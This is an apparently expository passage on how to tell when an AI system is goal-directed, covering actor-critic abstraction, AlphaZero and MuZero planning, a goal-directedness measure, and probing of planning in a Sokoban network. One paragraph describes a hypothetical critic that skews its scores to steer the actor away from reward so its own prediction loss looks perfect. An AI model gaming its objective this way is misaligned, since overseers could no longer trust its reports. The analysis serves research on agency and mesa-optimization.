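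The other diagram omits the critic and both internal utilities, which leaves A → S → R. The action is now a decision, and the reward is its utility. The state lies on the path between them, so the criterion allows the expected incentive. Kenton and colleagues regard this coarse-grained diagram as a less detailed but accurate description of the same system. In a comment under their forum post, Kenton wrote that he expected coarse-graining to preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many. He had no results to support this.

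### When a simpler model is faithful

A coarse diagram with fewer variables needs an argument that it is accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the earlier work gave none. They supply one using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly represents a detailed one.

One causal definition of an agent combines a utility function with a rationality relation, such as best response. A variable's mechanism is an agent if it always adopts a rule that the relation allows for that utility. The utility is a function of the variables in the model and need not be a separate variable. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, for example, giving each a utility variable would create two variables related logically rather than causally. In the actor-critic case, the reward can serve as the utility of the whole system.

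To compare a detailed model with a simple one, the modeller first matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model. A mapping *τ* then translates the detailed variables' values into the simple model's values, and a mapping *ω* translates interventions on mechanisms. The simple model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one if

*P*(*τ*(*V*) | do(*y*)) = *P*\*(*V*\* | do(*ω*(*y*)))

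for every intervention *y* on the matched mechanisms that *ω* translates. Here *V* stands for the variables of the detailed model and *V*\* for those of the simple one. In words, an experimenter can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and will get the same probabilities either way. This must also hold when the experimenter does nothing. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

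For the actor-critic system, Jørgensen and colleagues match the action, state and reward to themselves and leave out everything else. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities that the left and right levers light the lamp, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward when the lamp is dark and lit. The critic's scores are then

- Q(left) = *s*₀*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₀)*r*₀
- Q(right) = *s*₁*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*r*₀

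The actor pulls the right lever if its score is at least as high as the left lever's. A single agent that maximised reward would calculate the same two expected rewards and pull the lever with the higher one. Replacing the scores in the actor's rule with the formulas for these expected rewards gives the single agent's rule, so the two models agree for every wiring and every dispenser. Proposition 17 of the paper states that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one, and that the coarse model's action is a best-response agent with the reward as its utility.

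Subtracting Q(left) from Q(right) gives (*s*₁ − *s*₀)(*r*₁ − *r*₀), which has the same form as the expression for the mouse on ice. In the original example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Swapping the wiring changes the sign of the first factor, and a dispenser that dispensed more when the lamp was dark would change the sign of the second.

The formula also shows that the coarse agent passes the disconnection test, although the paper does not discuss this. If both levers light the lamp with probability 0.5, the first factor is zero, and changing the dispenser no longer changes the choice. The live-feed route planner failed this test because it scored the roads as if the driver would follow its advice. The critic's scores estimate what happens after the actor pulls each lever, so they become equal when the choice of lever no longer affects the lamp. Both systems have a part that maximises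 an internal score, but only the actor-critic system's score includes the effect of the output on the world.

This allows two true descriptions of one system. The actor adapts to an internal score and does not respond directly to the lamp or the dispenser, while the whole system adapts to how its actions affect both. Finding a search that maximises an internal number therefore doesn't show that the system containing it has no goal in the world. To find out whether it has one, an experimenter has to test whether changes in the world affect the number.

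### Parts that share a goal

The actor and critic form a single agent although their utilities differ, and two agents with the same utility might not form one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

If both agents choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there under best response. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The single-agent model therefore has one possible outcome where the detailed model has two, so it is not a valid abstraction. If each agent instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, which the paper calls *first mover rationality*, both choose 1 and the single-agent model is valid.

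Proposition 16 gives conditions under which coarse-graining cannot create agency from parts that never adapt. The abstraction must be strong, and the translation between the models must keep different values of a variable's causes distinct. Under these conditions, a variable in the simple model cannot be a non-trivial agent if its matching mechanisms in the detailed model stay the same however other mechanisms change. For example, an actor that always pulled the right-hand lever would not become a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

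An abstraction can also be approximate. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries who voted on how much their country would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels as if each country were a single agent. When each country adopted its median vote, the average error, summed over the countries, was 0.14, compared with 1.25 for a baseline that ignored the changes. When a random citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model's error was 5.08, worse than the baseline's 4.65. A similar comparison could measure how well the coarse model describes an actor with an imperfect critic.

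### What the result requires of the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues' equations give the critic the correct score for both levers. The critic's utility alone does not guarantee this, because W depends only on the score of the lever that the actor pulls. Suppose the critic learns only from those pulls. After the engineer swaps the wiring, the actor keeps pulling the right lever, and its score falls from 0.74 to 0.26. This ties it with the left lever, which still has its old score of 0.26. The paper's equations resolve a tie by choosing the second action, here the right lever, so the actor would keep pulling it and the critic would never update the left lever's score to the correct value of 0.74.

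In practice, random variation in the rewards would soon break this tie. But if the left lever's old score had been 0.1, the actor would have kept pulling the right lever, and the critic would have correctly predicted that lever's average reward. Both would be playing a best response, but the system as a whole would still be choosing the worse lever. An actor that sometimes tried the other lever would avoid this. Overrated actions are less of a problem, because the actor tries them and the critic then corrects their scores.

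The result also depends on the critic not using its influence over the actor. Suppose the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.74 and the left lever never does. An accurate critic gets about −0.19 on average, because it cannot predict each reward exactly. If the critic instead scored the left lever at 0 and the right lever at −1, the actor would pull the left lever, the reward would be 0 as predicted, and the critic would get 0, the best possible result. A critic with first mover rationality would therefore prefer to steer the actor away from the reward, and the coarse model would be wrong. This example is not in either paper, but Kenton and colleagues leave open the general question of which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rule.

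Jørgensen and colleagues model the rules that the parts settle on, not how they learn them. They note that learning programs that adapt to one another may cycle without settling, and that their models do not capture this. They suggest that a rationality relation could require only a rule within a fixed margin of the best response, which would suit actors and critics that learn only approximately.

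The mapping *ω* does not translate any intervention on the critic. Holding the critic fixed therefore has no counterpart in the coarse model, which is why the second row of the table does not contradict Proposition 17. For the same reason, the coarse model stops being accurate once engineers freeze the critic. If they freeze it after training and someone later swaps the wiring, the coarse model predicts that the robot will pull the left lever, but the robot keeps pulling the right lever.

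## A game program that searches in a model it has learned

An actor that follows a critic needs only one score for each action it could take now. A program that plays chess or Go has to look many moves ahead, so it also has to work out where each move would lead. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero use nearly the same search, but AlphaZero uses the true rules of the game, which its programmers supply, while MuZero uses a model it has learned from experience.

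*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that is given only the rules, starts with random play, and improves by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the outcome from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The trained program lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

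*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the rules in the search with three learned functions. The first turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value.

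Training compares the model's predictions with recorded games over five steps, checking the rewards, the eventual results and the moves that the search preferred. The model only has to predict the quantities that matter for planning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

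### One cycle of the search

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move the program might make. For each branch, the search stores how many times it has tried the move (*N*), the average value it has found beyond that move (*Q*), and the network's initial probability for the move (*P*). Each cycle of the search, called a simulation, has three stages.

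1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search follows the branch with the highest *Q* + *cP*√*T*/(1 + *N*), where *T* is the total number of visits to all branches at that point. The factor *c* starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The search repeats this choice until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** The program adds the new position, and the network gives it a value and move probabilities. AlphaZero works out the position from the rules. MuZero works out a hidden state from its learned model.
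3. **Backup.** The search passes the new value back along the path and updates the average and the count of every branch on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has tried move A 15 times and move B once. A has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.7, while B has an average value of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.82 for A and 1.15 for B, so the search tries B, which it has hardly examined. If the simulation of B returns a value of 0.2, B's average falls to 0.3. The formula now gives 0.83 for A and 0.82 for B, so the search goes back to A.

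In board games, both programs run 800 simulations before each move, then choose a move based on how often the search tried each option. After the opponent replies, the program searches again from the new position. The opponent never sees the moves that the program tried only in simulation. In *Selection vs Control*'s terms, the simulations are selection and the moves played over the game are control.

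### Changing the rules

Neither paper reports an experiment in which the rules change after training, so the following predictions come from reasoning about how the programs work. Suppose again that a chess tournament might count stalemate as a win for the player who forces it.

| Change | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament adopts the rule, and nobody changes the program | plays as before | plays as before |
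| The program's model adopts the rule, and the tournament does not | aims for stalemates, which count as draws | aims for stalemates, which count as draws |
| The tournament adopts the rule, and the program trains again | adapts only if someone edits its copy of the rules | adapts if its practice games follow the new rule |

The first two rows resemble the route planner, whose route changed when its map changed but not when the road did. The second row is more complicated for these programs, though. A programmer can edit AlphaZero's rules in a few lines, and its search will then find any stalemate within reach, because it takes the results of finished games from the rules. But it evaluates unfinished games using values its network learned when stalemate was a draw. Until it trains again, it will therefore undervalue positions where stalemate is still far off.

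MuZero has no such lines to edit. Its search even continues past the end of a game, because the network has learned to keep predicting the same value there. To change only the model, an engineer could train a copy on games scored under the new rule and enter it in a tournament that uses the old rule.

A smaller change to a learned model is also possible. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the motion of two colliding objects. The researchers edited the network's hidden state once to represent a different velocity for one object, and its predictions followed the altered motion for 12 steps. Similar edits to the objects' positions failed the researchers' checks. Editing the hidden state doesn't change the network's rule for how objects move, so it is an object-level intervention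 inside the model.

The third row shows the main difference between the programs. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, using its own copy of the rules to determine who wins. Unless someone edits that copy, more training will not teach it the tournament's rule. MuZero needs practice games that supply the legal moves and the result under the new rule. Some of those games would have to end in stalemate, or MuZero would have nothing to learn the new rule from. For chess, a programmer still has to write that rule into the practice environment. For a robot that learns from real outcomes, nobody would have to describe the change.

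If castling, a special move of the king and rook, were banned and MuZero were not retrained, the program would stop castling at once, because it receives a list of legal moves for the current position. It receives no such list for the positions it predicts during its search, so it might still plan to castle next turn and prepare for the opponent to castle.

The disconnection test also separates the two programs when we consider each together with its training. Suppose that throughout MuZero's practice games, an operator always enters the first legal move on the list, whatever the program chooses. All of MuZero's choices then lead to the same result, so an accurate model will predict the same value for each of them. Changing the stalemate rule will not change the move the search selects, provided that small errors in the values do not break the tie. In that case MuZero and its training pass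 the test, as the actor and critic did.

AlphaZero practises under its built-in rules, in which its chosen moves always take effect. If a programmer updates its stalemate rule and retrains it, it will play for stalemate even though the operator ignores its moves. AlphaZero and its training therefore fail the test, unless someone also writes the operator's behaviour into the rules. By this test, a program with a learned model can be an agent in relation to the real game even when a program with perfectly correct rules of chess is not.

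### How closely learned models match their environments

These predictions assume that training produces an accurate model. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the search more time. At Go, MuZero played as well as a search that used the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari games, more simulations improved performance only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. The paper suggests that the model may be less accurate for these games.

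*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines the model directly. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the sequence earned in the real task. The predictions were very accurate for short sequences, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for actions that the program usually chose. The errors were larger still for sequences that it rarely chose.

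In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also gave wrong values to the better policies that the same program learned later. A search can hardly find a good policy if its model gets that policy's value wrong.

Later versions of MuZero train the model differently. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, whose model also learns to predict its own next hidden state, and Stochastic MuZero, which can play games of chance such as backgammon. He and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to methods with additional training objectives.

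More recent studies examine whether models predict the *effects* of actions. A search depends on these effects because it compares moves. It still chooses the right move if the model overrates every move by the same amount, but it may choose the wrong one if the model is wrong about the difference between two moves, even if its predictions are good on average.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured this difference in simulated robots. Vakalis ran the same actions from the same state in the simulator and in a learned model, then compared the actions' effects five steps later. The comparison looked at effects on the speed of the torso for Cheetah, a running robot, and on the speed of a hinge for Finger Spin.

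A model could fail this comparison only because its hidden state contained no usable information about speed. Vakalis therefore first checked that a simple readout could recover the current speed from the hidden state and could detect the actions' effects when given the real outcomes. The table shows how well the readout recovered the effects from real outcomes and from outcomes predicted by two kinds of model, LeWorldModel and PreJEPA. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than predicting that the actions make no difference.

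| Task and model | From real outcomes | From imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

The readout recovered real outcomes more accurately than any of the 11 models predicted them, but only four models did clearly worse than predicting no effect. In the three Cheetah versions of LeWorldModel, the hidden state as a whole changed much as it did with real outcomes, but the part of the change that concerned speed went in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An overall comparison of hidden states would have missed this error.

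Vakalis also studied five sizes of TD-MPC2, which plans in a model that it trains on task rewards. The versions that predicted the robot's movements less accurately tended to earn lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Errors in predicting rewards were small and nearly equal across the five sizes. The largest version was among the best at predicting rewards and the worst at predicting movements, and its score collapsed.

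This is a reason for concern about MuZero, which is also trained without directly checking its predicted positions. But the evidence is limited to five related models on one task, and the study did not include MuZero. The LeWorldModel results also cover only predictions, so they do not show whether a planner using that model would perform badly.

Work on other kinds of model has found a similar gap. *CivWorldBench* (2026) asked language models to predict events in simulated worlds. Most predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all misjudged its size so badly that predicting no effect would have scored better. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) had nine video models continue scenes under changed physical conditions. Some pairs of videos were almost identical even though the change should have made them differ. Neither study involved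 a search, but both suggest that a realistic forecast is poor evidence that a planner can rely on a model.

Correcting a model once may help only temporarily. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model called STORM on the platform game CoinRun. Its predictions of the terrain were 72.2% accurate at one step and 61.3% accurate eight steps later. Replacing part of its internal state with values computed from the real screen raised accuracy to 96.4%, but it fell to 70.0% over the same eight steps. MuZero reads the real board before every move, which limits this loss of accuracy to the moves it simulates within one search.

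### How search exploits a model's mistakes

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of overrating any given inferior move enough to rank it above the best move. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one inferior move ranks above the best move is about 10% with 10 inferior moves, 63% with 100, and more than 99.9% with 800. A search that considers more options therefore needs a more accurate model.

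MuZero has some protection from errors in its learned model because the network's move probabilities guide its search. To remove this guidance, Jinke He and colleagues made all moves equally probable. They also replaced the value network's estimates with estimates from random play in the model. The unguided search failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. It had some success at balancing the pole, but much less than the same search using the task's true dynamics.

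In the pole task, the guided search stayed closer to the program's usual actions, where the model's errors were smaller. The guidance thus keeps the search where experience has already corrected the model, but it also limits how much planning can improve on the network's own choices. Guided search in the learned model improved on those choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than search with the true dynamics did, and did not improve on them in Breakout.

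Failures like these can show whether a search is looking for the best predicted result or the best real result. Where the model is right, both kinds of search choose the same moves, so good play doesn't distinguish them. Where the model overrates a bad move, a search for the best predicted result will choose it and a search for the best real result will avoid it. An experimenter can test for the difference by increasing the number of simulations. If the predicted result improves while the real result gets worse, the search is following the model. If the earlier failures came only from running too few simulations, both results should improve.

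The published results only partly fit this pattern. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari tests, performance fell only slightly in searches much longer than 100 simulations. Jinke He and colleagues measured the size of the model's errors but did not separate overestimates from underestimates, so the unguided search may have failed because it entered unfamiliar situations rather than because it specifically favoured overrated moves. AlphaZero can also make such mistakes because, although its rules are exact, its values for unfinished games are learned estimates.

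### Measuring how strongly a choice pursues a result

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure of degree, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a choice by supposing that it is aimed at a particular utility than by guessing at random.

The calculation does not assume that the system is perfect. For every level of skill, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single choice, this policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility). When *β* is zero the choice is random, and as *β* grows the best option becomes more certain. With *n* options, the measure is

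max over *β* of E[log *π*<sub>*β*</sub>(*D*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *D* is the option the system actually chose and *π*<sub>*β*</sub>(*D*) is the probability that the policy gave it. The average is over the system's actual behaviour. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits. In the paper's example, a mouse that can go towards or away from cheese scores 1 bit if it always goes towards it and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time.

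The same calculation works for a simplified game program that is not in the paper. Suppose every position has two moves, one that always wins (+1) and one that always loses (−1). The program plays the move its model rates higher, which is the winning move in 70% of positions.

- **Relative to the modelled result**, we can predict every move with certainty. The average log probability is 0. For random guessing it is −1, so the program scores 1 bit.
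- **Relative to the real result**, the best prediction gives the really better move a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to *β* ≈ 0.42. The average log probability is 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ −0.88. The program scores −0.88 − (−1) ≈ 0.12 bits, or 1 − *H*(0.7), where *H* is the entropy of a two-way choice.

If a better model raised the agreement to 90%, the second score would rise to 0.53 bits, although the search itself had not changed.

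The calculation holds only if the stakes are equal in all positions. Suppose the difference in utility between the two moves is three times as large in the 30% of positions where the program chooses the worse move as in the rest. The program still plays the better move 70% of the time, but it does slightly worse on average than random play, and its score relative to the real result falls to about 0.01 bits.

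A low score may reflect a poor model or a lack of effort to reach the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures can fail to distinguish being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it. In the game example, calculating both scores helps separate these explanations. A program with a perfect model that deliberately played the worse move 30% of the time, at random, would score 0.12 bits relative to both the modelled result and the real one. The program with the poor model scores 1 bit relative to the modelled result and 0.12 bits relative to the real one. But any program that always plays its model's top choice scores 1 bit relative to the modelled result, no matter how bad the model is.

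The score also depends on the choice of utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that any deterministic policy can get the highest possible score relative to its own actions if the researcher may choose a flexible enough utility. Easy goals produce low scores. In a small grid world, enlarging the target area lowered the optimal policy's score relative to reaching it, because more policies could then do well.

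The measure also describes behaviour only in the conditions the system meets. If an opponent steers the game into unfamiliar positions where the model is right only half the time, the program's score relative to the real result falls from 0.12 to 0, even though the program is the same.

A change of rules can also leave the score too high. Suppose a program has a perfect model and the tournament then swaps winning and losing. If nobody updates the program, it will lose every game but still score 1 bit relative to the real result, because the measure gives the same score for always choosing the worst option as for always choosing the best. The paper suggests that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. It also suggests that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit past behaviour, but leaves this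 to future work.

The measure is zero if the choice cannot affect the utility. This resembles the disconnection test but does not check whether the system stops adapting. The route planner with an accurate live feed fails that test, but it could still score 1 bit relative to the driver's arrival time while she follows its advice. It would score 0 once she ignored it.

Researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment to calculate the measure, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. To calculate it relative to the modelled result, they also need the model's scores. AlphaZero and MuZero store these scores in the search tree, but if a network has learned to plan without a separate search procedure, researchers must first find the search inside it.

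## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without being given a planner

Programmers wrote the search in AlphaZero and MuZero, so anyone can inspect it. Researchers have also found signs of search in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Nobody designed this network to search, and its training rewarded it only for playing well.

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so good play requires looking many moves ahead.

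The network uses a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its three layers are laid out like the board, and each holds 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. The numbers carry over from one move to the next. The training is model-free, which means nobody supplies the rules of the game or adds a module that learns to predict the next position.

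The first evidence of planning came from giving the network more time before it moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that feeding it the opening position ten times before its first move raises its solve rate by 4.7%. Extra time would help a program that searches, but it might also help a network that applies a complicated set of rules of thumb. *Looped Actor* (2026) also uses Sokoban to study extra computation, in newer networks that repeat the same layers before each move.

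### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They define a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly.

They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so the probe had little ability to compute a plan itself.

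The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A similar probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Even when it was also given the eight neighbouring squares, it scored no more than 0.42 for any direction. The network must therefore have computed most of the information about future pushes.

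A plan must contain information about more than the next move. The checklist for planning in networks of this kind in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) therefore requires predictions that reach several steps ahead. Bush and colleagues' probes meet this requirement because they predict pushes up to the end of the game.

When the researchers drew the predicted pushes on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Some early routes were impossible, for example because the player could not get behind a box to push it, and the network later replaced them. In other levels, its early plan sent two boxes to the same target, and it later redirected one of them.

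Specially built levels tested whether the network uses extra time for this process. In each, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target looks like progress but blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two extra steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. We would expect this if the plan has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

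### Editing the plan

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed how the network played.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. In some levels, these were routes for the player to walk to the boxes, and in others, they were routes for pushing a box. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the box or player probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

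As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five sets of patterns.

| Layer edited | Player's path: probe patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
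| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns did better than the random patterns in every layer. The random patterns' success varied widely between the five sets, but they worked surprisingly often, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the squares on the short route. The edits to the box's route in the third layer are the most convincing, because random patterns almost never worked there.

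Edits could also improve the network's play. The researchers used another 200 levels with blocked corridors, none of which the network could solve without extra time. Adding the pattern for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This had much the same effect as giving the network extra time.

### How a route grows

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar network to find out how it builds these plans. They found that most of the plan is stored in a form that can be read without a probe. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which each hold one number per square, and many channels represent a direction. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square.

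The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not simply due to the number of channels erased.

The network extends its plan using *kernels*, small grids of weights that carry activity from each square to its neighbours. In a row of squares numbered 1 to 6, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the network first marks "right" on square 2 and on square 5, from which one push would move the box to the target. One kernel extends the first mark forwards to square 3, where a push from square 2 would leave the box. Another extends the second mark backwards to square 4. The marks now form a connected plan to push the box right from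 squares 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A wall produces a negative number in the path channels. The same kernels spread this number back along the route, which weakens the marks until another route can replace it. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises through training. The network clearly compares routes, and the numbers in its path channels work somewhat like scores. But Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and the scores only partly match the training reward. That reward deducted 0.1 for every move, but the path channels contain no penalty for length. The network usually finds short routes because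 they connect sooner.

The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares from completion and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore shows a preference for short routes in normal play, although its scores do not include one.

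### Changing the plan, the predicted result or the game

Bush and colleagues' edits to the network's plan show that the plan causes its moves. This is necessary for planning but not enough for the causal definition of agency, which requires that the network would choose differently if its moves had different consequences. Moving the pins on a music box's cylinder also changes its tune, though the box doesn't respond to what the tune brings about. The edits don't test for that kind of response, because they change the plan and leave the consequences of the moves as they were.

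| What changes | What researchers have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored plan | added patterns for another route | the network usually follows the new route |
| The stored consequences of a move | reversed the signal that a wall blocks the way | the plan goes through the wall |
| What a move does in the game | added and removed visible walls | the plan often changes, but not always |

The second row is the closest equivalent to editing a route planner's map. In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers near one wall positive. The network then tried to connect the box and the target through the wall. They repeated the edit on moves from 512 levels where a negative number seemed to be cutting a route short. In the long-term path channels, which store moves 10 or more steps ahead, the edit preserved the neighbouring part of the route in 85.1% of cases. In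 the short-term channels the figure was 48.9%, possibly because negative numbers there also have other functions.

This edit makes an impossible push look possible, so the network seems to respond to its own representation of what a push does. But the negative number is stored in the same channels as the plan, so making it positive changes the network's information about the wall and also adds a piece of route to the plan at that square.

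A cleaner experiment would leave the plan alone and change the kernels. An engineer could alter the kernels for "right" so that they extended a route diagonally, up and to the right, as if every push to the right moved a box that way. Suppose a target lies two squares up and two squares to the right of a box. The network would normally need pushes in two directions. If it plans from predicted results, the altered kernels should make it plan two pushes to the right, which in the real game would leave the box two squares too low. Neither paper reports such an experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of the network's weights by 1.2, which let plans extend further on large boards, but this changed the strength of the marks and not where a push was supposed to move a box.

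The third kind of change is to the game itself. Suppose a programmer swaps the left and right controls without retraining the network. The player stands to the left of a box, and the network chooses "right" to walk towards it, but the player moves left. The network receives the new position, plans a slightly longer walk to the right, and chooses "right" again, probably until the player reaches a wall. It responds to the player's position but not to the new effect of its moves. Its memory could in principle record that the controls are swapped, but training on the ordinary game never rewarded it for using such a record.

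Like other frozen policies, the network would adapt to swapped controls if engineers retrained it. They could also swap the controls at random during training without showing which setting was in force. To do well, a network would then have to use its first few moves to work out the setting, and it might later adapt to a swap without retraining. Neither paper includes this experiment. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC network trained on a different game, Mini PacMan, which suggests that training can fit the plan to the game. But Mini PacMan differs from Sokoban in much more than the effects of moves.

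In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", before it began the line that would end with one of them. When they suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the model often wrote a line with a different ending. This is strong evidence of a plan in a far more general system than the Sokoban network. But as in the Sokoban work, the researchers edited the plan and not the represented consequences. To test the consequences, they would have to alter the model's information about which words rhyme and see whether it chose another ending. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations like Lindsey's hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to all its inputs.

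### Is a new wall a new consequence?

After the game had begun, Bush and colleagues added a wall on a route the network was planning to use. In all five examples, the network found another route within a few steps. They also removed walls to open a better route. The network switched to it in three examples and kept its old plan in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

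With the new wall in place, a push that used to move the box leaves it where it is, and the network changes its plan without retraining. This meets the definition only if the push counts as having new consequences. Whether it does depends on how we model the layout, because the network receives a picture of the board, including the new wall, before every move.

- **If the layout is an input,** the network follows one rule throughout, such as "take the direct route if it is open and the detour if it is blocked". The new wall changes the input, as rain does for a sprinkler with a sensor, and the rule stays the same.
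- **If the layout is part of the mechanism that determines what a push does,** the network's rule only turns the positions of the player and boxes into moves. The wall then changes this rule from "direct" to "detour", and the definition counts the change as adaptation.

On the second description, the two failures to use a new opening don't matter much, because leave-one-out discovery draws an arrow if the rule responds to any change in the layout, and it responds to the added walls.

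A programmer could separate how a wall looks from whether it blocks movement, by blocking a square without drawing a wall on it or by drawing a wall that blocks nothing. The last two rows of this table are predictions.

| Wall in the picture | Wall in the game | Route the network plans |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | direct |
| yes | yes | detour |
| yes | no | detour, although the direct route is open |
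| no | yes | direct, so the box stops at the hidden wall |

If these predictions are right, the network adapts to the wall shown in the picture, not to the wall that stops the box. A route planner with a live feed likewise follows the feed even when it is wrong. In ordinary Sokoban the picture is always correct, so the network's plan matches the real layout. The network receives no such information about the rules of movement, so it can only have learned them in training.

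### Levels without a player

Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes close to the disconnection test. They gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player, so its moves could have no effect. The network still formed routes that connected the boxes to the targets. We would not expect this from a system that adapted only while its output had effects.

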